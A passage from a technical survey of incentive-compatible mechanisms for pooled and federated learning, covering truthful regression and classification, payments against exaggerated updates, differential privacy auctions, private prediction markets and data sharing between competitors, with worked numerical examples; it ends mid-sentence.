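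For larger models, Huang and colleagues fit the answers of about d/2 randomly drawn holders exactly and use the remaining freedom to minimise squared error. The worst-case factors are:

| Coefficients in the model | Best rule without a lottery | Best lottery, if holders care about absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.98 |

Whether the lottery keeps holders honest depends on what they care about. If they care about squared error instead, the third holder can lower its expected loss from 20.3 to 18.3 by reporting 12, because it loses less from the small chance of a 3-point error than it gains from pulling the mean closer to its own value. Huang and colleagues prove that no lottery can beat d + 1 in this case. These factors also describe only the worst-case data. With 2, 4 and 9, the median's total squared error of 29 is lower than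 the lottery's average of 39.

Huang and colleagues also cite a 2015 laboratory study by Perote and co-authors, who found more misreporting under least squares than under a line-fitting method that lets no one gain by misreporting.

### Yes-or-no answers

In classification, holders may disagree about which label a case should get. If each holder has one case, the mediator can minimise the number of errors and nobody gains by lying. If holders have several cases each, they can gain by lying, as in regression. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2008) designed truthful, approximately optimal mechanisms for the simplest version, in which the mediator must label every case positive or every case negative. The choice between 0 and 1 for the 101 holders is a problem of this kind.

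A mediator can handle richer classifiers if all the holders label the same cases. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Strategyproof Classification with Shared Inputs*, use variations on a random dictator. The mediator draws one holder at random and returns the classifier that best fits that holder's labels. A holder's report matters only if the mediator draws that holder, who then gets the classifier it likes best by reporting honestly.

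A short calculation limits the damage. Let eᵢ be the number of holder i's labels that the best common classifier gets wrong. If the mediator draws holder i, the classifier it returns gets at most eᵢ of that holder's labels wrong. It can therefore differ from the best common classifier on at most 2eᵢ cases, and it gets at most 2eᵢ + eⱼ of holder j's labels wrong. Averaged over the draw, the total number of errors is at most

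3 − 2/n

times the minimum. *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* (2011) proves that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a lower factor when holders have equal weight, because every truthful mechanism in this setting has to pick a dictator at random.

Without shared cases, no truthful mechanism for learning conjunctions or linear separators guarantees a total error within any fixed multiple of the minimum (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2010). A conjunction is a rule such as "a foreign card and a large amount", and a linear separator compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

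A random dictator mechanism also loses the usual benefit of pooling data. If holders disagree because their labels are noisy readings of the same truth, training on one holder's labels wastes the information in everyone else's.

### Exaggeration in federated learning

Federated learning lets a holder exaggerate its updates in every round. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) give an example with four holders, whose best values for a single parameter are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5. The third holder's errors count three times as much as the others'. Honest training ends at 1.25. If the first holder triples every update it sends, training ends at about 0.94. The first holder's squared error then falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third holder's weighted error rises from 1.69 to 3.39.

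Every holder can lose if they all exaggerate their reports. Chakarov and colleagues also analyse a game in which each holder estimates its own mean and chooses a factor by which to multiply its report. Suppose there are many holders, and their true means vary as much around a common centre as the centre varies around zero. In equilibrium, each holder doubles its report, which doubles everyone's expected squared error. The conflict disappears if all the holders have the same mean.

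To discourage exaggeration, the mediator charges holders for long updates. If holder i sends mᵢ, a list of changes to the parameters, its payment in that round is

C × (‖mᵢ‖² − the average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other holders),

where ‖m‖ is the length of the update and C sets the size of the payments. The mediator needs only the updates it already receives, and the payments add up to zero. With three banks, two of which send honest updates of length 1, the rule gives:

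| What the first bank sends | The first bank pays | Each other bank pays |
|---|---|---|
| An honest update of length 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same update, tripled | 8C | −4C |
| An honest update of length 2, because its data are unusual | 3C | −1.5C |
| Nothing | −C | 0.5C |

The last row shows a serious limitation, since a bank that sends nothing receives money. The theorem excludes this by restricting what holders can do. If g is the honest update, a holder can send only

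a × g + b × noise,

with a factor a of at least 1. It can choose a and b at random or change them from round to round, and it can also bend the update's direction, as long as the update still goes at least as far in the honest direction as g does. It cannot shorten its update. The definition in the paper formally allows a to be −1 as well, but the proof does not cover this case, and a reversed update costs no more than an honest one because it has the same length.

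Within these limits, Chakarov and colleagues prove that if the others are honest, a holder's best strategy is nearly honest. In each round, the exaggerated part of its update has an expected squared length of at most ε², and the added noise is at most ε in size. The mediator chooses ε, and halving ε doubles C. An honest holder also gets close to the most it could. When everyone is nearly honest, training converges at the usual rate.

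The proof needs three assumptions about the holders' losses and rewards:

- Each holder's loss is smooth, so its slope changes by at most H times any change in the parameters.
- Each holder's loss is strongly convex, so it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount m and has a single lowest point.
- The value a holder gets from the final model changes by at most L times any change in the parameters.

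Even when these assumptions hold, the payments can be impractical. C has to cover everything an early exaggeration might change later, and the formula for it multiplies together one factor for each remaining round:

2 × (1 − 2γm + γ²H²),

where γ is the size of the learning step. With small steps, each factor is close to 2. C depends on the square root of the product, which approaches 10¹⁵ when 100 rounds remain. The bound on what an honest holder might give up grows in the same way, so over long training runs the theorem says little unless ε is extremely small.

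### What remains unproved for deep networks

A deep network's loss is not strongly convex. It can have many low points, and a small change in an early update may send training towards a different one, so the proof's limit on the gain from exaggerating no longer applies. The regression theorems do not cover deep networks either. Dekel and colleagues' results require a convex class of models, but a network usually cannot reproduce the average of two other networks' predictions if all three are the same size. Huang and colleagues leave non-linear models and deep learning to future work, although they note that the same conflict can arise whenever people have a stake in a model that learns from their feedback.

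The support for the payment rule in neural networks therefore comes from experiments. Chakarov and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten characters, judge the sentiment of tweets and predict the next character in Shakespeare. They divided the data among three holders, two honest and one that exaggerated. They replaced the theorem's changing C with a constant.

Without payments, exaggeration benefited the dishonest holder in the handwriting and Shakespeare tasks but helped it only marginally in the tweet task. With a large enough C, the holder did worse the more it exaggerated. The rule also worked with federated averaging and when the mediator took the median of the updates for each parameter. Taking the median by itself reduced the effect of exaggeration. But the dishonest holder followed a fixed strategy throughout each run, so the tests do not show how well the rule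 would work against a holder that adapts its lies during training.

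## Privacy as a cost to the holder and as a cover for lies

Federated learning keeps records with their holders, but a server can sometimes reconstruct those records from the model updates that holders send. Holders therefore have an honest reason to distort their updates, and a mediator may struggle to tell whether a holder did so to protect privacy or to deceive.

### What an update gives away

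Suppose a hospital trains a linear model to predict how many days a patient will stay, using the patient's age, blood pressure and a constant term. If it computes an update from one patient's record, the three numbers it sends are proportional to

error × age, error × blood pressure, error × 1,

where the error is the model's prediction minus the actual stay. The server divides the first two numbers by the third and gets the patient's age and blood pressure. Since it knows the model and the size of the training step, it can also work out the prediction and the error, and from those the length of the stay.

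An update from 1,000 patients adds up their contributions, which hides most individual contributions. But if the model has a parameter for a rare diagnosis that only one patient has, that patient alone determines how the parameter changes. Averages can also reveal one patient's data. If 19 patients stayed 5 days on average and adding a twentieth raises the average to 5.5, the twentieth stayed 15 days.

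### A limit on what one record can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from a published result. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV, and the number is 40 or 41 depending on one patient. It adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which each step of one unit away from zero makes a value less likely by a factor of e^ε. Any figure it publishes is then at most e^ε times as likely with one count as with the other. If an observer knows about everyone else and gives the last patient even odds of having HIV, the figure can raise that probability only so far:

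| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Highest probability the observer can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 99.3% |

No later calculation on the published figure can weaken the differential privacy guarantee. But the guarantee covers one person's record. For datasets that differ in m records, the bound on the ratio of output probabilities grows from e^ε to e^(mε). With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 patients, the bound is e^100, which is too large to give any useful protection. A hospital can therefore protect each patient and still reveal its overall death rate to a competitor.

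### Buying privacy at auction

Some privacy is lost whenever ε is above zero. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) treats this loss as something people can sell. The data holders in its model are patients whose yes-or-no answers a hospital already has on file. A patient cannot lie about her answer, but she can lie about v, the value she puts on her privacy. She loses εv if the hospital uses her answer with privacy level ε.

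The formula follows from the definition of differential privacy, which ensures that using her data changes the probability of any future event, such as an insurer turning her down, by a factor of at most e^ε. Her expected wellbeing therefore changes by at most a fraction of about ε, so v measures everything she has at stake.

Ghosh and Roth prove that an accurate count requires nearly everyone to give up a little privacy. To get within 25 of the true count among 1,000 patients with probability at least two-thirds, an analyst has to buy at least ε = 0.01 of privacy from at least 900 of them. Drawing a small random sample doesn't avoid this, because everyone who might have been drawn loses some privacy.

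Their auction for an analyst with a fixed budget buys from as many patients as it can, in order from the lowest reported v to the highest. Suppose 1,000 patients have values of 1, 2, 3, ..., 1,000 euros, and the budget is 8,100 euros. The auction buys ε = 0.01 from each of the first 900 patients and pays each of them 9 euros, which is what the 900th loses. It counts the yes answers among them, adds 50 as a guess for the other 100, and adds Laplace noise. The result is within 160 of the truth at least two times in three.

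Honesty is a dominant strategy, as in a second-price auction. If the analyst fixes the accuracy instead of the budget, a VCG auction pays each of the 900 patients 9.01 euros, the smallest amount any excluded patient would lose by taking part. Whether the budget or the accuracy is fixed, no truthful rule that buys the same amount of privacy from every seller at one price does better.

### When the price itself is revealing

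A patient who has just received a diagnosis may ask for much more money for her data, and the higher price then reveals the diagnosis that the noise was meant to hide. Ghosh and Roth show that no mechanism that compensates everyone can produce a useful count if it must hide both people's answers and how much they value their privacy, and if those values can be arbitrarily high.

Their proof starts from the fact that in any useful count the patients' individual ε's add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.288. If every patient values privacy at a million euros or more, the analyst must pay at least 288,000 euros in total. But under differential privacy, a total that is impossible for one set of patients is impossible for every other set, because zero times e^ε is still zero. So the analyst can never pay less than 288,000 euros in total, even if the patients barely care about privacy. The same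 argument works with a billion euros in place of a million, so no finite payment is enough. Capping the values would avoid the problem, but patients above the cap would not take part, and they may be the sickest.

This proof relies on exact zeros and on outsiders seeing the total payment. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) proves a similar result without either assumption. Its argument starts with patients who all answer no and don't care about privacy, then changes one patient's answer to yes and gives her an enormous v. The mechanism can pay her no more than it would pay an indifferent patient with the same answer, because otherwise the indifferent patient would claim the enormous v too. This payment cannot compensate her for any noticeable loss, so the published count must hardly depend on her. Setting her v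 back to zero therefore hardly changes the count either. After the same two steps are repeated for every other patient, everyone answers yes, yet the count still looks much as it did when everyone answered no.

Nissim and colleagues get around this problem for cases where people with the sensitive answer value privacy more, as is plausible for HIV. They assume that a patient with HIV cares only about being distinguishable from HIV-negative patients who value privacy no more than she does. With 1,000 patients, a budget of 8,000 euros and ε = 0.01, their mechanism pays 8 euros to everyone who reports a privacy value v of at most 400 and uses their answers. It pays the others nothing and counts them as negative. An HIV-positive patient above the cut-off loses no privacy, because the mechanism would also have counted her as negative if she had been HIV-negative with a lower v.

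Patients below the cut-off do best by being honest, and nobody loses by taking part. But the count misses every positive patient above the cut-off. Nissim and colleagues prove that even in this setting, no mechanism with finite payments is accurate for all possible values. They also describe an earlier approach by Fleischer and Lyu, which assumes that everyone knows how values are distributed among positive and negative patients. This approach is accurate and compensates everyone, but it fails if the designer has those distributions wrong.

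An organisation's asking price can also reveal information about it. For example, a bank that suddenly doubles the price of its fraud data may have had a bad year.

### Paying for honest answers as well

These auctions assume that the data are already verified. Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2015), in *Truthful Linear Regression*, let participants lie about their answers, such as how much they drink, while the mediator verifies their other characteristics, such as age. The mediator sees everything participants report, and its mechanism combines privacy noise with peer prediction:

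1. The mediator splits the participants into two groups at random. It fits one model to each group and one to everybody.
2. It adds noise to all three models and publishes the one fitted to everybody.
3. For each participant, it computes a prediction p from the other group's model and a prediction q from what the participant's own report implies.
4. It pays the participant a − b(p − 2pq + q²), where a and b are constants.

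This is a version of the quadratic scoring rule, with q as the forecast and p in place of the truth, so honest reporting is a group's best strategy if the other group's model is right on average.

Each participant's payment has to depend noticeably on her own report, or lying would cost her nothing. Full differential privacy would rule out that dependence. Cummings and colleagues therefore use joint differential privacy, which limits what others can learn about her report from anything they see, including their own payments, but lets her own payment depend on it.

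One unusual record can change an ordinary regression by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise can hide its influence. Cummings and colleagues use ridge regression, which limits each record's influence by penalising large coefficients. But the penalty also pulls the coefficients towards zero, which biases the other group's predictions, and a participant earns the most by shifting her answer to match that bias. If the penalty grows more slowly than the number of participants, both the bias and the noise shrink as more people take part.

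Under one setting the theorem allows, having 16 times as many participants cuts ε to an eighth of its former value and halves the bounds on the total payment and on the share of participants who might lie or stay away. The most a participant could gain by lying falls to 1/32 of its former value, but so does the payment per head, so lying becomes no less attractive relative to her pay.

Total payments can shrink only because the paper assumes that a participant's loss rises at most in proportion to ε². If the loss were εv, as in Ghosh and Roth, 16 times as many people each losing an eighth as much would need twice the total compensation. The guarantees are also for very large numbers of participants, so they might suit a survey of a million phone users but offer little assurance for a pool of 13 banks.

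### Privacy as a source of honesty

If a published model hardly depends on any one report, a holder can hardly change it by lying. Ghosh and Roth credit this observation to Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar. Let u(x) be what outcome x is worth to a holder, and suppose it is never negative. If the rule that picks the outcome is ε-differentially private in the holder's whole report, then

E[u | lie] = Σ u(x) Pr[x | lie] ≤ e^ε × Σ u(x) Pr[x | truth] = e^ε × E[u | truth].

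At ε = 0.01, a holder that expects 100 from honesty can get at most about 101 by lying. A coalition of 20 such holders can raise each member's payoff to at most 122. The bound needs no payments or test cases, and it applies whatever the others report. It even covers interdependent values, because the inequality holds for any u. (The impossibility theorems of Jehiel and Moldovanu still stand, since they concern exact honesty and efficiency.)

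The inequality also works in the other direction, so an honest report cannot be worth much more than a false one. If the holder in the example invents its report, it still gets at least 99. Collecting real data at a cost of 2 would leave it with 98, so it does better by inventing the report. Kobbi Nissim, Rann Smorodinsky and Moshe Tennenholtz raised the related objection that even a small gain gives holders a reason to lie if they can easily find the profitable lie, as they can in McSherry and Talwar's own mechanism.

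They also proposed a repair that mixes the private rule with a second rule that penalizes lies. Suppose a lie gains at most 1 under the private rule and loses at least 50 under the second. If the mediator randomly uses the second rule one time in forty, a liar loses at least 1.25 on average from the second rule and gains less than 1 from the private one, so honesty is strictly best. The mediator has to find such a second rule and accept worse outcomes whenever it uses that rule.

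A holder that values privacy may lie even under a rule that is both exactly truthful and differentially private, because a lie can reveal less about the holder than the truth would. David Xiao pointed out this problem. Yiling Chen and co-authors then designed rules that remain truthful when holders take their loss of privacy into account, including one for votes between two candidates.

### A private market for hypotheses

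Abernethy and Frongillo's market publishes its hypothesis after every change, so anyone can see what each participant contributed. Bo Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy designed a private version in 2015. A participant can alter the hypothesis directly or submit a data point, which the market treats as a bet that the test cases will resemble that point.

The simplest case is a market in shares that pay one dollar if an event happens, where the share price is the current prediction. The mediator keeps the true number of shares sold secret and sets prices from a noisy count. It reuses noise across blocks of trades because each trade affects every later price, so if it added fresh noise at each step, the noise needed to hide a trade would grow with the number of trades. With 1,024 trades, each noisy count contains about ten pieces of noise. The error in each count grows only with powers of the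 logarithm of the number of trades.

But participants can make money from the noise. Suppose a trader thinks the right price is 50 cents. She buys when noise pushes the price down to 45 cents and sells when it pushes the price up to 55. She expects to profit each time without contributing any information, and the mediator bears the loss. Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, prove that a mediator can limit its losses in markets of this type only if e^ε grows faster than the number of trades. Even if e^ε only equalled the number of trades, a thousand trades would allow the probabilities that the definition is meant to keep close to differ by a factor of 1,000.

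*Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) fixes this with a fee on each trade. The fee covers what traders can expect to win from the noise, but a trader who thinks the price is far enough off still expects to profit after paying it. The mediator's worst-case loss still rises slowly with the number of traders, because prices must respond less to each trade to keep the noise from distorting them.

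The mediator keeps its total loss under a fixed limit, however many traders arrive, by running the market in stages, each with room for four times as many traders as the one before. Only a limited number of traders can profit by correcting the price, so if a stage fills up, the fees from the rest exceed the mediator's worst possible loss and pay for the start of the next stage.

The limit can be high, though. For a market in a single event with a standard pricing rule, ε = 1, and noise that moves the price by at most 5 cents with 95% probability, Frongillo and Waggoner's formula guarantees only that the mediator loses no more than about 90,000 dollars. In an ordinary market where one share moves the price by at most 5 cents, the mediator risks about 3.50 dollars. The actual loss could be far below the limit, but with a fee of 5 cents, traders are sure of a worthwhile trade only when the price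 is more than 10 cents from their own estimate.

Frongillo and Waggoner sketch how to extend the fix to buying data for machine learning. They leave open the case where participants edit a model's parameters directly, as in linear regression.

### Noise that hides the holder

In these mechanisms the mediator sees the individual reports, so it can check them before adding noise. Holders that do not trust the mediator have to protect their records before sending anything, which makes checking much harder.

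In the earlier example, five holders had 20 samples each, and one of them degraded its average with noise of standard deviation 10. If each sample lies within a range of 50, changing one record moves a holder's average by at most 2.5. Laplace noise of standard deviation 10 then gives each record differential privacy with ε of about 0.35, so the degraded report could just as well come from a holder protecting its patients' privacy.

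If the holder declares its noise, the mediator can give the report less weight, and the error from combining all five is 1.24 instead of 5. But a rival may be happy to declare its noise and contribute almost nothing. If all five holders have honest reasons to add noise, pooling loses most of its value:

| Who adds noise, at ε of about 0.35 | Expected squared error of the common average | Error for a holder that also uses its own records |
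|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The mediator, once | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Each holder | 21.0 | 4.2 |

A holder working alone has an error of 5. The mediator needs much less noise because changing one record moves the mean of 100 samples by at most 0.5. Having the mediator add the noise also removes a possible cover for cheating, since holders no longer have a reason to add it themselves.

Secure aggregation can bring most of this benefit to holders that do not trust the mediator. Suppose three banks want to add up 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its report and the other subtracts. If the secret numbers are 40, 13 and 88, the banks might send

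5 + 40 + 13 = 58, 7 − 40 + 88 = 55, 9 − 13 − 88 = −92.

The server adds these up and gets 21, but it cannot work out any bank's figure. Real systems draw the secret numbers so that each report looks completely random. Because the server learns only the total, each bank can add a small share of the noise required for the total.

Most methods for rewarding honesty need the individual figures that this procedure hides. Correlated Agreement compares one holder's answers with another's, Dorner and colleagues charge each holder for its distance from the average, and Chakarov and colleagues charge for the length of each update. The server also cannot compute a median from a total. If a bank reported 500 instead of 5, the total might look strange, but the server could not identify which bank had caused it.

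The holders could compute the scores under encryption too, so that the server learns only the total and each holder's payment. But payments can also reveal reports. If the payments sum to zero, all the holders but one can add up theirs and work out what the last one received. Cummings and colleagues conclude in their paper on markets that under exact budget balance, each holder's payment must be differentially private in that holder's report, which makes the payment almost entirely noise.

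Cummings and colleagues design a betting scheme that balances only on average, so the mediator covers any difference. Each bettor's score affects her own payment, but it affects other bettors' payments only through a random draw. To keep anyone from losing more than her stake, the scheme multiplies each bettor's expected profit or loss by 1 − e^(−ε). At ε = 1, a level of privacy they think may be acceptable in practice, 63% of the original incentive remains. At ε = 0.1, less than 10% remains, and the mediator would need stakes more than ten times as large to make lying as costly as before.

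## When the holders compete with one another

A holder that pulls the common model towards its own cases harms the others only as a side effect. A bank that competes with the other holders may want to harm them, because it wins customers when their models do badly. Dorner and colleagues study this motive in the simplest setting, where all the holders want to estimate the same mean.

### A reward that rises with rivals' errors

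In their game, each holder's reward is

(the average squared error of the other holders) − λ × (its own squared error).

λ measures how much a holder cares about its own accuracy. At λ = 1, the holder would accept one more unit of error for itself in exchange for one more unit in its rivals' average error.

Each holder can attack the others by adding random noise or a bias to the sample average it reports. After the mediator returns the average of all the reports, the holder can defend itself. It corrects for whatever it added to its own report, then mixes the corrected average with its own sample average, which gets a weight β. It uses only the corrected average when β = 0 and only its own sample average when β = 1.

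In the earlier example, five holders with 20 samples each had an expected squared error of 5 alone and 1 in an honest pool. Suppose one of them adds noise of variance 100 to its report. The mediator divides the noise by five when it averages the reports, so the noise adds 100/25 = 4 to the variance of the common average. If the other four trust the average, their expected squared error returns to 5, and the noisy holder's reward rises by 4 with no loss to itself.

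The others can limit the damage by giving more weight to their own samples. If the noise adds v to the variance of the common average, a holder's error is

(1 − β)² × (1 + v) + 5β² + 2β(1 − β).

With v = 4, the best weight is one half and the error falls from 5 to 3. But the rival can then add more noise:

| Variance of the rival's noise | Error with full trust | Best weight on own samples | Error with that weight |
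|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 400 | 17 | 0.80 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 401 | 0.99 | 4.96 |

As long as the noise is finite, the common average contains some information, so a sensible holder gives it some weight. More noise then hurts that holder and benefits the rival, so the rival always has a reason to add more. Dorner and colleagues conclude that the game has no equilibrium in which every holder's noise and bias are finite, even if holders choose their strategies at random.

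In practice, a holder might not dare to send a report that is very different from the rest. An appendix to the paper considers holders that add noise only up to some limit. An equilibrium then exists, in which every holder adds as much noise as the limit allows. If the limit is a variance of 5, the same as the sampling variance of an honest average, each holder has an error of 1.67, so pooling is still well worth it. If the limit is 100, the error is 4.2.

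### A charge for standing apart

To restore honesty, Dorner and colleagues use the balanced charge described earlier, which costs each holder C times its squared distance from the average report and goes to the other holders in equal shares. In the example, the rival's noise raises its own expected squared distance by (4/5)² × 100 = 64, so its charge goes up by 64C. The noise also pushes the average away from the other four reports, which adds 4C to each of their charges. The rival receives a quarter of each of those increases, or 4C in total. Its net cost is

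64C − 4C = 60C.

It gains 4 from its rivals' errors, so adding noise doesn't pay if C is above 4/60 = 1/15. The same C deters any amount of noise, because the gain and the cost both grow in proportion to the variance. With N holders, the threshold is

C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1).

There must be at least three holders. Two holders are always equally far from their average, so their charges cancel out.

Above the threshold, a holder does worse by adding noise, whatever the others do. Avoiding bias is best only if the others avoid it too, so full honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. The mediator needs the reports but not the variance of the data. It also has to express C in money, so it must know how much a holder would pay to raise its rivals' error by one unit.

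The theorem allows the bias to depend on the holder's samples, but not to be correlated with the sampling error in its average. It therefore doesn't cover a holder that multiplies its average by three, or one that sends an invented number without looking at its data. This exclusion matters because a good guess can incur a lower charge than an honest report. A holder that knew the true mean and reported it would face an expected charge of 0.8C before redistribution, compared with 4C for reporting the average of its 20 samples.

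An honest holder with unusual data can also be charged as much as a saboteur. If a hospital's patients have a true mean 10 units away from everyone else's, its expected net payment is 60C, the same amount the rival pays for adding noise. The theorem allows holders' means to differ, but only if no holder can tell in advance that it is unusual. Dorner and colleagues warn that holders who expect to be outliers may not take part, although their data could be especially valuable to the model.

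They also claim no protection against large coalitions. Suppose three of the five holders agree to add 10 to their reports. The average moves by 6, so the colluders are 4 away from it and the honest holders are 6 away. Each colluder receives a net 10C and each honest holder pays 15C, while the bias adds 36 to the honest holders' squared error. If only two of the five collude, each colluder pays 15C.

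### Punishing with noise instead of money

Competitors may be unwilling to pay one another, so Dorner and colleagues also designed a version without money. The mediator sends each holder its own copy of the average, with added noise whose variance is C times the squared distance between that holder's report and the average. A holder that distorts its report therefore gets a worse estimate, much as in the scheme Chen and colleagues use to make holders collect data.

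The first published versions of this theorem were wrong, because a holder can escape the punishment by ignoring the mediator's figure and using only its own samples. Its error is then 5 no matter how much noise the mediator adds, so it can send a report with unlimited noise and ruin the estimates of everyone who still trusts the pool. Dorner and colleagues found the error while trying to formalise the paper with a language model in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

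The corrected theorem limits how much weight a holder can give its own samples:

β < 1 − 1/√(Cλ(N − 1)²(1 + C)).

Dorner and colleagues point out that a larger C brings this limit as close to 1 as the mediator likes. But honest averages also differ by chance, so a larger C means more noise for honest holders. With five holders and λ = 1, their formulas give:

| C | Most weight a holder can give its own samples | Error of an honest holder |
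|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 82% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 4.6 |

At C = 10, the mediator deters nearly everyone, but pooling is hardly better than working alone. Dorner and colleagues argue that a limit on β is natural for a holder that insists on improving its own estimate at least a little. This limit does not apply to a rival that joins only to do damage.

### Many rounds of training

In federated learning, a competitor can add noise to its update in every round. Dorner and colleagues apply the charge for distance round by round, with a constant Cₜ for round t. They prove that a rational holder then keeps the size of its noise in that round below

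8 × L × U × N / (Cₜ × (N − 2) × m × √(T + η)),

whatever the others do. Here T is the number of rounds, L limits how fast the model's loss changes with its parameters, U limits how strongly the holder's reward reacts to everybody's losses, m measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, and η comes from the schedule of step sizes. The mediator can make the noise as small as it likes, though not zero, by raising Cₜ. Training then converges about as fast as it would with honest holders.

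The charge this requires falls as the number of rounds grows, whereas in the payment rule of Chakarov and colleagues the charge grows exponentially with the number of rounds remaining. Dorner and colleagues avoid this because, in their setting, if two training runs differ only because of noise in one round, each further step brings them closer together. With a small constant step size, the expected squared gap might shrink by 10% per round, leaving less than 1% of it after 50 rounds.

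This result covers only some kinds of lies. A holder can only add noise that averages zero, and it must fix the amount for every round before training starts, so it cannot push the model steadily in one direction or respond to how training is going. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss and a fresh sample from each holder in every round. Neural networks trained repeatedly on the same records satisfy neither condition, so the evidence for them comes from simulations on handwriting and tweet data.

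### Would competitors join at all?

A competitor can also protect its lead by staying out of the pool. In the five-holder example with charges, a holder that joins an honest pool expects a reward of 1 − λ. If it stays out and the others pool their 80 samples, their error is 1.25 and its own is 5, so its reward is 1.25 − 5λ. It therefore does better by joining whenever λ is above 1/16. This threshold is low because staying out raises the others' error only from 1 to 1.25.

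The calculation changes if one refusal would end the project. Staying out then gives 5 − 5λ, and the holder joins only if λ is below 1. A holder with a veto will therefore use it if it cares more about its rivals' errors than about its own.

Dorner and colleagues take λ as given. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, instead derive the incentive to share from a model of the market. Their running example is a city with a few large taxi firms, which use data on demand and traffic to schedule their drivers. A firm with n records has a cost per kilometre of

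a + b/nˢ,

where a is the cost with a perfect model and b is what a firm without a model could save. The exponent s is between 0 and 1, and it is smaller for harder learning tasks, where accuracy improves more slowly with data. Another number, γ, measures how similar the firms' services are. It is 0 if customers see them as unrelated and close to 1 if they see them as nearly identical.

Suppose there are two firms and they can share either everything or nothing. If they compete by choosing how many kilometres to offer, the profit formulas imply that a firm gains from sharing when

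2 × (its own saving per kilometre) > γ × (its rival's saving per kilometre).

If they compete on price, the 2 becomes 2 − γ², so the condition is harder to meet. The smaller firm always gains because it saves more. A firm with twice as much data as its rival gains only if their services are different enough:

| Learning task | Sharing pays if γ is below (competition on quantity) | Sharing pays if γ is below (competition on price) |
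|---|---|---|
| Easy (s = 1) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Harder (s = 0.5) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Very hard (s = 0.1) | 0.71 | 0.59 |

This matches Tsoy and Konstantinov's general finding that firms are more willing to share when their products are less alike and the task is harder. Their model rules out lying by assuming that each firm knows how many records its rivals have and what distribution those records come from, and that firms that agree to share do so. If a rival could overstate how many records it has, it might persuade the larger firm to accept a deal that loses that firm money.

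### Who gets the results first

When full sharing would make one party lose its lead, the mediator can still control when each party gets its results. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (Azar, Goldwasser and Park, 2016) is motivated by research groups that compete for credit. A group earns credit for how much its publication improves on the previous one, and the later the group publishes, the less that credit is worth.

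Suppose three laboratories could each link two genes to a disease using their own patients, but could link twelve by pooling their data. The mediator gives four genes to the first laboratory, lets it publish, then gives four more to the second and the last four to the third. If credit falls by 10% with each place in the queue, including the first, the laboratories earn about 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9 units of credit, assuming none can add to what it receives. Each would have earned 2 alone, so all three join.

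This works because the pooled data reveal far more than the laboratories could find separately. Pooling adds much less when the holders are estimating a mean. In the five-holder example, a holder's own 20 samples reduce the variance from 100 to 5, an improvement of 95. All 100 samples together reduce it to 1, an improvement of 99. The mediator cannot divide 99 among five holders so that each gets at least 95, and Azar and colleagues conclude that collaboration is impossible in such cases.

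Even when there is enough to share, a good order of publication can be hard to find, because every group also learns from the publications before its own. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of groups grows. Azar and colleagues give fast methods for special cases, such as when there is a known limit on how much anyone can learn from each group's publication.

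The groups can replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol that computes the results jointly and releases them in the right order. But the protocol cannot check whether a group entered real data. Azar and colleagues assume that participants are truthful. They consider this reasonable in science, where a group's reputation suffers if others cannot replicate its results, but they acknowledge that businesses might lie.

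### The wish to know what others do not

In *Sharing information with competitors*, Brânzei, Orlandi and Yang (2018) leave out timing and make exclusive knowledge part of the reward. A holder's payoff is the number of new items it learns minus the largest number any other holder learns.

Suppose bank A knows of ten fraudulent accounts that bank B doesn't, and B knows of four that A doesn't. If they exchange everything, A learns four accounts and B learns ten, so A's payoff is 4 − 10 = −6 and B's is 6, and A refuses. If they swap one for one, each learns four accounts and both payoffs are zero. With only two holders, one's payoff is always the negative of the other's, so no exchange can benefit both, and a mediator can at best make them indifferent.

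Adding a third bank creates a reason to take part. If A stays out and B and C swap four accounts each, A's payoff is −4. If A joins and all three learn the same number of accounts, its payoff is zero. A bank may therefore share to avoid falling behind, even though it gains no advantage over anyone.

Brânzei and colleagues assume that holders can hide items but cannot invent them. For three holders, they construct a mechanism in which submitting the full list is a dominant strategy. For larger groups, they offer a truthful mechanism only if each holder must submit its whole list or nothing. The same restriction allows a truthful mechanism for computing an average. They suggest enforcing this restriction by having a trusted authority sign the data digitally, or by having someone check the data later and punish cheats. Either safeguard would rule out the noisy report that ruined the average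 in the five-holder example.

### Helping a rival without letting it catch up

A mediator can also preserve the stronger firm's lead by limiting how much the weaker one improves. Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, consider two firms that sell predictions. All customers prefer the more accurate model, but some will pay more for accuracy than others, so the firms can charge different prices as long as their models differ in accuracy. If the models become equally accurate, each firm undercuts the other until the price reaches zero.

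Suppose there are 1,000 customers and the most demanding one would pay 1 for a perfect model. Werner and colleagues' formulas then give these revenues:

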